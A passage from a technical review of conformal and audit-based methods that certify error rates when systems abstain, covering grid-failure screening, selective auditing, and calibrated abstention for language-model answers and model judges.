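The list of failures and their outcomes is fixed before the audit, so the only randomness is in the choice of sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of overloads in the group that passes is at most $\alpha$, regardless of the state of the grid or the quality of the score. Sampling without replacement makes the errors in the audit dependent, but the guarantee still holds because the observed share varies less than it would under the binomial model.

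The guarantee is slightly weaker for the unaudited part of the group. If the audit covers a share $f$ of the group, all the overloads might be in the rest, so a limit of $\alpha$ for the whole group becomes $\alpha/(1-f)$ for the unaudited part. For example, a 5% limit becomes 6.25% when the audit covers 20% of the group.

On three public test grids, Manoharan compared the method with thresholds set from historical data, using a limit of 15% and $\delta$ = 10%. On two of the grids, between 50% and 86% of the failures that the historical threshold skipped caused overloads once the load increased. Adaptive conformal inference could not bring the rate on the largest grid below about 50%. Under heavy load, 97% of one set of failures received the same score, which predicted no overload, although all of them caused one, and no threshold can separate cases that have the same score.

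With audits, at most 1.2% of the skipped failures caused overloads on any of the grids. The method saved 75% of the simulations on one grid and 29% on another, where the score was worse. When a new control policy doubled the overload rate on a more heavily loaded grid, the saving shrank to 16%. A poor score therefore means more simulations but doesn't weaken the guarantee. A grid with only 173 possible failures was too small for the method to certify anything at a target of 5%, so it simulated them all.

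The method works because every case in a batch can wait for the audit. If a service releases each answer at once, a random audit can certify only answers that people have already received.

### Which cases get labels

Online methods and audits require labels showing whether the system's answers were right, but many services collect labels for the cases it declines instead. At threshold 0.80 in the table, the system declines 600 of the 2,000 cases, and staff who handle those would find that the model was wrong on 111. Their work yields no labels for the other 1,400, so their records would look the same even if the error rate among the answers doubled. Recalibrating on these records alone would mean using declined cases to judge the answered ones.

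Some services get feedback only on the answers they release. A chatbot's users, for example, may rate the answers they receive, but they can't rate an answer that was withheld. For this situation, Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method that draws a threshold at random for each question, giving higher probability to thresholds that have done well. If the system answers a question with a score of 0.85, the user's rating shows how every threshold up to 0.85 would have done, since each would have released the same answer. The method therefore learns much faster than if each rating applied only to the threshold in use. The random draws sometimes let through a doubtful answer, but the method can't learn about low scores without releasing some of these answers.

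The method controls the error per answer over the whole stream, even if an adversary chooses the questions in response to earlier decisions. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, 30,000 questions and $\delta$ = 5%, the proven bound allows the error per answer to exceed the target by about 7.5 percentage points if the system answers everything, and by more if it abstains on some questions. Reducing this margin to one point would take well over a million questions.

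In experiments the method did better than this, but its error rate still depended on the mix of questions. Lee and colleagues combined an easier and a harder set of trivia questions in streams of 60,000 questions, with a target error rate of 10%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, 7.0% of answers were wrong when the harder set supplied 20% of the questions, and 13.8% were wrong when it supplied 80%. Across the tests, error rates were about 5% to 7% on the easier set and 16% to 21% on the harder one, whatever the mix.

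A service that already sends its doubtful cases to staff can estimate the errors in its own answers by auditing a few of them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every case below the threshold to an expert and spot-checks each case above it with a small probability $\gamma$. At $\gamma$ = 5%, an error found in a spot-check counts as 20 errors, because on average 19 others like it went unseen. This inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of errors above the threshold. Errors found in spot-checks raise the threshold, and errors found below it lower the threshold slightly.

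Their main target is the share of the model's errors that escape review. At threshold 0.80 in the table, 49 of the 160 errors (31%) would escape without spot-checks. Reducing this to 10% would require a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95, where only 1% to 2% of the answers are wrong. With a worse model, the same target can be far too lenient. If a model is wrong on 5,000 of 10,000 cases and 10% of those errors escape, those 500 errors could make up half of 1,000 unreviewed answers.

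After enough cases to produce $n$ errors in expectation, the share that escapes is within

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

of its target, with no assumption about the data. The share here is the expected number of escaped errors divided by the expected number of errors. With $\eta$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 5%, the gap is at most $120/n$, so getting within one percentage point takes 12,000 errors. For a model that is wrong on 8% of cases, that means 150,000 cases. A variant of the method limits the error per case instead. Its margin is $120/T$ for $T$ cases, so 12,000 cases are enough.

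This simple rule may audit more cases than necessary. Gibbs and colleagues also give an algorithm whose audit rate approaches the lowest possible, with a gap that shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$. They prove that no algorithm can close the gap faster in general, because errors are observed only in audited cases. In tests on unsafe chatbot responses, interview annotation and data labelling, the methods generally came close to their targets, but the efficient algorithm missed slightly more errors than its target allowed on one of the two safety datasets and on ImageNet.

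An operator can test the error per answer by applying the exact binomial test to the spot-checks, which are a random sample of the answers. Suppose the system in the table handles 10,000 cases a month and answers 7,000 of them, with a true error rate of 3.5%. Spot-checking 5% of the answers gives about 350 labels and a 30% chance of certifying the 5% target for that month. Checking 10% raises the chance to about 60%. Both figures hold only if the auditor is always right, as Gibbs and colleagues assume. If the auditor misses one error in five, a system that gets 6% of its answers wrong will appear to get 4.8% wrong.

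## Guarantees for language-model answers

Every method so far assumes that each calibration answer is either right or wrong and that someone can tell which. A language model writes free text, so a right answer can take many forms, and the model may answer the same question differently the next time. Before any guarantee applies, the operator has to fix how the model produces its answers and how to decide whether an answer is correct.

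### What has to stay the same

For a language model, a case consists of a question, the text the model writes, a confidence score and a grade. As before, a guarantee covers only the configuration the operator calibrated. That includes the mix of questions, the instructions around each question, the model version, the grading rule and the sampling settings, such as the maximum length and the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is). If the score comes from comparing ten sampled answers, or the model searches the web, those steps are part of the configuration too.

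A small change in settings can greatly change the error rate. Chen and Li limited Qwen3-8B to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per mathematics problem. Without intervention, the model usually ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and it answered 7.6% of the problems correctly and only 0.4% incorrectly. When a program cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, correct answers rose to 28.6% of the problems and incorrect answers to 10.6%.

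Sampling answers at random does not invalidate the proofs, because the random draw is part of the case. But several answers to one question form a cluster, like several images of one patient. Balaji therefore keeps one solution per problem in each repetition of his experiments.

### Agreement with a grading rule

Exact match, the simplest grading rule, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* that this rejects valid answers that are worded differently, so the calibrated system abstains far too often. They instead use textual entailment, which counts an answer as correct if the reference must be true whenever the answer is. For example, "The tower stands in Paris, by the Seine" entails "The tower is in Paris". However, an answer that adds a false detail also passes, because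 it still entails the reference.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) checked several grading rules by hand on 100 answers from each of two datasets. A rule that counts how many of the reference's words appear in the answer made no mistakes on trivia questions with short answers, but made 13 on puzzles about people's schedules, where the answers are often long. A related rule that also penalises extra words made 45. A rule that accepts an answer if a language model rates its similarity to the reference at 7 or more, on a scale from 0 to 10, made 4.

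A guarantee calibrated on such grades bounds disagreement with the grader, not the true error rate. Among the answers the system gives,

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le P(\text{grader rejects}) + P(\text{wrong and grader accepts}).$$

If the certificate limits the share of the system's answers that the grader rejects to 5%, and another 3% are wrong but accepted, the true error rate can be as high as 8%. This total assumes that the 3% is also a share of the answers the system gives. If it is a share of everything the model writes, and the system answers only half the time, undetected errors could make up 6% of its answers, for a total of 11%. If the grader instead misses 3% of the *wrong* answers, the true error rate is at most 5%/0.97, or about 5.2%.

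The operator also has to estimate how many errors the grader misses. Suppose an automatic grader produced the error counts in the table of 2,000 cases. At threshold 0.80, the certificate limits the share of answers the grader rejects to 4.4%. A person checks 100 randomly chosen answers that the grader accepted and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of all the answers the grader accepted could still be wrong. The combined limit on wrong answers is therefore about 7%, and the probability that at least one of the two bounds fails is up to 10%. Lowering the combined limit to 5% would take more than 500 such checks with no errors.

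Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow for grader error in the same way, but their guarantee holds on average. For the schedule puzzles, four mistakes in 100 checks give $(4+1)/(100+1)$, or just under 5%. With a 5% target for the measured error rate, the true error rate may therefore average up to 10%.

When the grader rejects right answers, it does not weaken the bound on true errors, but it makes the system look less accurate than it is, which leads to unnecessary abstention.

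### From averages to certificates

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues were among the first to give a language model's abstentions a statistical guarantee. They had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question once at temperature zero and ten more times at a high temperature, then asked it how many of the ten matched the first answer. They used this count as the confidence score and set the threshold for abstaining with conformal risk control. The guarantee limits the error per case on average, although they also tried high-probability bounds.

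With 3,200 calibration puzzles and a 10% target, the system declined 12% of the test puzzles and gave wrong answers to 8.2%, so 9.3% of its answers were wrong. When the score was the probability the model assigned to its own words, the system declined 22% of the puzzles and gave wrong answers to 8.4%. This also met the target, which applies to all puzzles, including those declined, but 10.8% of the answers were wrong. The probability of a long text depends heavily on its length, so it is a poor guide to whether the text is right.

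Lee and colleagues certified the error per answer by adapting Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to entailment labels. People have to provide these labels, which is expensive, so a second version uses an entailment classifier to label additional answers and allows for the classifier's mistakes in the certificate.

### Six tests

Developers now routinely use language models to judge other models' output, and two of the later tests concern such judges. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had models choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with people's. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had models decide, without seeing the reference answer, whether an answer to a factual question was correct.

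*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used another kind of judge to select answers to competition problems: Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Balaji tested several scores for whether a model's reasoning on school mathematics is right, and Chen and Li calibrated models that work under a token limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) calibrated seven models on trivia and common-sense questions. "Alignment" in the title means agreement with a reference answer.

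The table gives one setting from each test, except for Balaji, where it averages over seven models and three scores.

| Test | What counts as correct | Guarantee | Target error | Acceptance rate | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, chatbot replies | One person's preference | Certificate, per answer | 15% | 63% | 14.2% |
| Badshah and colleagues, trivia | Another model's grade | Certificate, per answer | 10% | 63% | 8% |
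| Bourigault and colleagues, competition mathematics | Reference answer | Certificate, per answer | 15% | 48% | 2% |
| Balaji, school mathematics | Reference answer | Certificate, per answer | ¾ of the model's own error rate | 16% | Typically 94% of the target |
| Dong and Shinnou, trivia | Similarity to the reference of at least 0.6 | Certificate, per answer | 5% | 62% | 4.0% |
| Chen and Li, advanced mathematics | Reference answer | Average, per case | 6.5% | 22% | 5.8% of cases |

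The system in the last row submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of all problems, which was 26% of the answers it submitted. This makes the result the weakest for someone reading the answers, although it looks like one of the strictest.

### Model judges

Jung and colleagues found that the usual confidence scores work badly for language-model judges. When GPT-4 stated its confidence in words, a judgement that matched the human choice ranked above a mismatched one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They raised this to 72% by showing the judge several sets of example preferences, each from a different annotator, and averaging the resulting probabilities. They also arranged the judges in a cascade, in which a comparison passes from a cheap model to a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is too low.

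The calibration used 500 human preferences and a failure probability of 10%, with fixed-sequence testing and the exact binomial bound. In the chatbot test, the system met its target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. When GPT-4's threshold was chosen from the observed agreement, with no safety margin, the target was met in only 54% of splits.

The reported average disagreement rate, 14.2%, is closer to the target than this test should allow. With a 63% acceptance rate, about 316 of the 500 calibration comparisons get an answer, and the exact test passes only if the judges disagree with people on at most 38 of them, or 12%. The rate on new comparisons should be about the same. The gap is similar at a 20% target. The method is sound, but these figures are hard to reconcile with 500 independent labels.

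Disagreement among human annotators also limits how strict a target can be. In a related test, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons that the system judged, and 82% did on the more contentious ones that it declined. Even on the comparisons it judged, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would disagree with about one in ten individual labels, so a 5% target would be very hard to meet.

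*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* extends the same researchers' earlier method, *SCOPE* (2026), which also compares pairs of replies and uses a score designed to cancel the judge's preference bias. In the newer method, a judge that is unsure reads the top three web search results and judges again, abstaining only if it is still unsure. On questions from Google searches, with a 20% target, this raised one judge's acceptance rate from 7% to 82%. The certificate covers all the verdicts together, so verdicts given after a search could have a higher error rate than the rest.

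A 7-billion-parameter model with access to the reference answers supplied the grades in this test, so the certificate bounds disagreement with that model's grades. Three of the four judges belong to the same model family, Qwen, and may share some of its mistakes.

The main results also lack a correction for the search over thresholds. The method tries every pair of threshold values found in the 1,000 calibration cases, up to a million pairs, and keeps the passing pair with the most verdicts, but the theorem holds for a pair fixed in advance. Badshah and colleagues also report a version with the Bonferroni correction. For a million pairs and a 5% target, that correction raises the smallest sample that can pass from 59 error-free verdicts to 328. The error averaged over splits stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset, but that average does not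 show how often the error for individual thresholds exceeded the target.

### Proofs as evidence

Bourigault and colleagues had a model write 32 solutions to each of 378 problems and grouped those with the same final answer. For each of the four most common answers, a second model translated the problem and answer into a formal statement, and a program searched for a proof that Lean would accept. The system then chose the most common answer that had a proof.

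A missing proof is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since the translation may have failed or the search may have run out of time. A proof of a rare answer is also weak evidence that it is right if a more popular answer has no proof. The chosen answer was right 96% of the time when answers with proofs accounted for at least 75% of the 32 solutions, and 20% of the time when they accounted for less than 25%. The system therefore answers only if enough of the solutions have usable translations and proofs, and if the proved answer is far enough ahead of the strongest unproved answer.

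The researchers tested 125 combinations of thresholds for these three requirements on 151 calibration problems, using the Bonferroni correction. For a 15% target, a combination needs at least 49 accepted problems to pass, even with no errors. A general-purpose translation model led to proofs for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151, so a certificate was practically impossible, and the procedure certified nothing in any of 20 random splits. With a model specialised in formal proofs, 79% of problems had a proof and 17 of the 20 splits produced a certificate. With a larger version of that model, only 64% of problems had a proof and 13 splits produced a certificate.

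Choosing one combination on separate development data and testing only that one reduces the minimum from 49 problems to 19. This produced certificates in 12 of 20 splits with the general-purpose translator and in all 20 with the smaller specialised one.

Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but the statement proved may not match the original problem. For one problem whose answer was 129, the formal statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. After checking by hand 45 examples produced with the general-purpose translator, the researchers estimate that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the problem. The certificate is still valid because it counts an answer as correct only if the answer matches the reference. It is a claim about final answers in general, so it does not show that Lean has verified a particular answer.

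A much simpler score, the number of solutions that agreed on an answer, worked better on these problems. Always giving the most common of the 32 answers led to 9% errors, already below the 15% target. Abstaining when too few solutions agreed let the system answer 89% of problems with 3% errors, without Lean. The specialised translator with Lean reached 2% errors but answered only 48% of problems.

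### Strict targets and weak scores

The acceptance rates in the table of six tests depend heavily on the target. The next table shows how many verdicts Qwen3-14B, one of the judges Badshah and colleagues used, gave on answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | 5% target | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects (PopQA) | 19% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
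| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% |
| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 0% | 5% | 56% | 81% |

An acceptance rate of 100% means the judge met the target without abstaining. At a 5% error target, the system declined nearly all the verdicts on the two harder sets, largely because the scores did not separate wrong verdicts from correct ones well enough. For example, a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, was wrong on just under a quarter of the HotpotQA answers. If its scores had singled out the errors, it could have met a 10% target by declining about 15% of its verdicts, according to the minimum abstention formula, but it declined 96%.

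Dong and Shinnou's results vary just as much from model to model. Their score, semantic entropy, measures how widely ten sampled answers differ in meaning. With a 5% target, most of the models answered between 24% and 72% of the trivia questions, but one older model, Vicuna-7B, got a certificate in only one of 100 splits. The choice of bound also mattered, since six of the seven models got no certificate at that target in any split with Hoeffding's inequality.

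When certificates were rare in these experiments, test error tended to exceed the target. On the common-sense questions, Vicuna-13B got a certificate for a 5% target in 14 of 100 splits, and its test error in those splits averaged 5.5%. On the trivia questions, Vicuna-7B got only one certificate, with a test error of 5.7%. These results fit Balaji's warning about procedures that seldom issue a certificate.

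Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides the failure probability by the number of thresholds. Their experiments instead use what they call fixed-sequence testing, but their algorithm does not stop at the first failure and returns the loosest threshold that passes, so neither the theorem's proof nor the proof for fixed-sequence testing covers it. The grading rule for trivia is also doubtful, since a sentence with the wrong year can be very similar to one with the right year.

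Labels were scarce in Balaji's experiments, and every score led to an acceptance rate below 0.1%. He had seven models, with up to eight billion parameters, solve school mathematics problems, and calibrated on 67 to 158 problems per model, about as many as an expert might grade by hand. With a 5% target, a 10% failure probability and the Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds, a threshold needs at least 104 accepted solutions to pass, even if all of them are correct. Four of the seven calibration sets had fewer than 104 problems.

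A procedure can fail to certify even a trivial error target. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 9% of the problems, so a certificate that its error rate is at most 9% should in principle let it answer all of them. With 74 calibration problems, the test required 58 accepted solutions without an error. The calibration set contained about seven errors, so the score had to rank all of them among the bottom 16 solutions. The procedure issued this certificate for at most 5% of calibration sets, whichever score it used.

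The best score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With Qwen3.5-4B and a target error rate three quarters of the model's own, the Bonferroni procedure accepted 39% of solutions on average with the probe and 11% with a score based on word probabilities. Balaji's simulations suggest that a better score also reduces the number of labels needed. If the score ranks a right solution above a wrong one 76% of the time, his improved procedure accepts half the solutions once it has about 500 calibration problems, but at 66%, even 3,000 problems are not enough. An operator can use training data to measure how well the score ranks answers, and so estimate whether more labels are likely to produce a certificate.

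Other language-model tests, including those of SC-LEC and of Salem and colleagues' hierarchy of groups, also led to near-total abstention. None of the six tests used the strongest models of 2026. A model that makes fewer errors could meet a 10% target without abstaining, but operators would then probably want a stricter target, which takes more labels to certify.

### A new task or a new way of choosing answers

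Balaji also applied thresholds calibrated on school mathematics to six other benchmarks, covering science, common sense and logic. Each target was the model's error rate on school mathematics. The error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, benchmark and score where the new task was harder, by up to 28 percentage points, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In a typical combination, the error rate among accepted solutions was 94% of the rate without abstention, so the threshold barely separated right solutions from wrong ones.

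A certificate can also fail on the same task if the operator starts using the score to choose between answers, commonly by sampling many solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. This favours right solutions, but also wrong ones that happen to score well. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, accepted solutions had an error rate of 0.87 times the target when the model wrote one solution per problem, and 1.52 times the target when the operator kept the highest-scoring of 32. These figures cover only the calibration sets that produced a certificate. Among all calibration sets, the share with a test error above the target stayed below 10%, because most sets produced no certificate.

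Calibrating on solutions chosen in the same way restores the guarantee, but in three of Balaji's four main combinations it cut the acceptance rate to 0.5% or less. In the fourth, choosing the best of 32 solutions had made the model more accurate, and acceptance rose from 9% to 22%.

Error control held up well under some changes made after calibration. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on replies from one set of chatbots, tested them on replies from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, when more than half of the pages in the combined old and new results had changed. The error rate stayed below every target they tried, and the acceptance rate moved by at most six percentage points. In both tests the questions came from the same source as before, which may be why the thresholds held up,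 and neither test guarantees that they will hold up under another change.

When the task changes, new labels can restore the guarantee without retraining. Chen and Li moved a model trained on one set of mathematics problems to a harder set, where it answered 30.3% of problems incorrectly without a threshold. Calibrating on a few hundred labelled problems of the new kind reduced this to 5.8%. Raising the token limit from 4,000 to 8,000 let the model finish more answers, and the share of problems answered incorrectly without a threshold rose to 41.8%. A separate calibration for that limit reduced it to 6.5%.

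All six tests used benchmark questions or recorded preferences, and none took place in a live product or a clinic. Questions to a live service have no reference answers, and they change as its users change.
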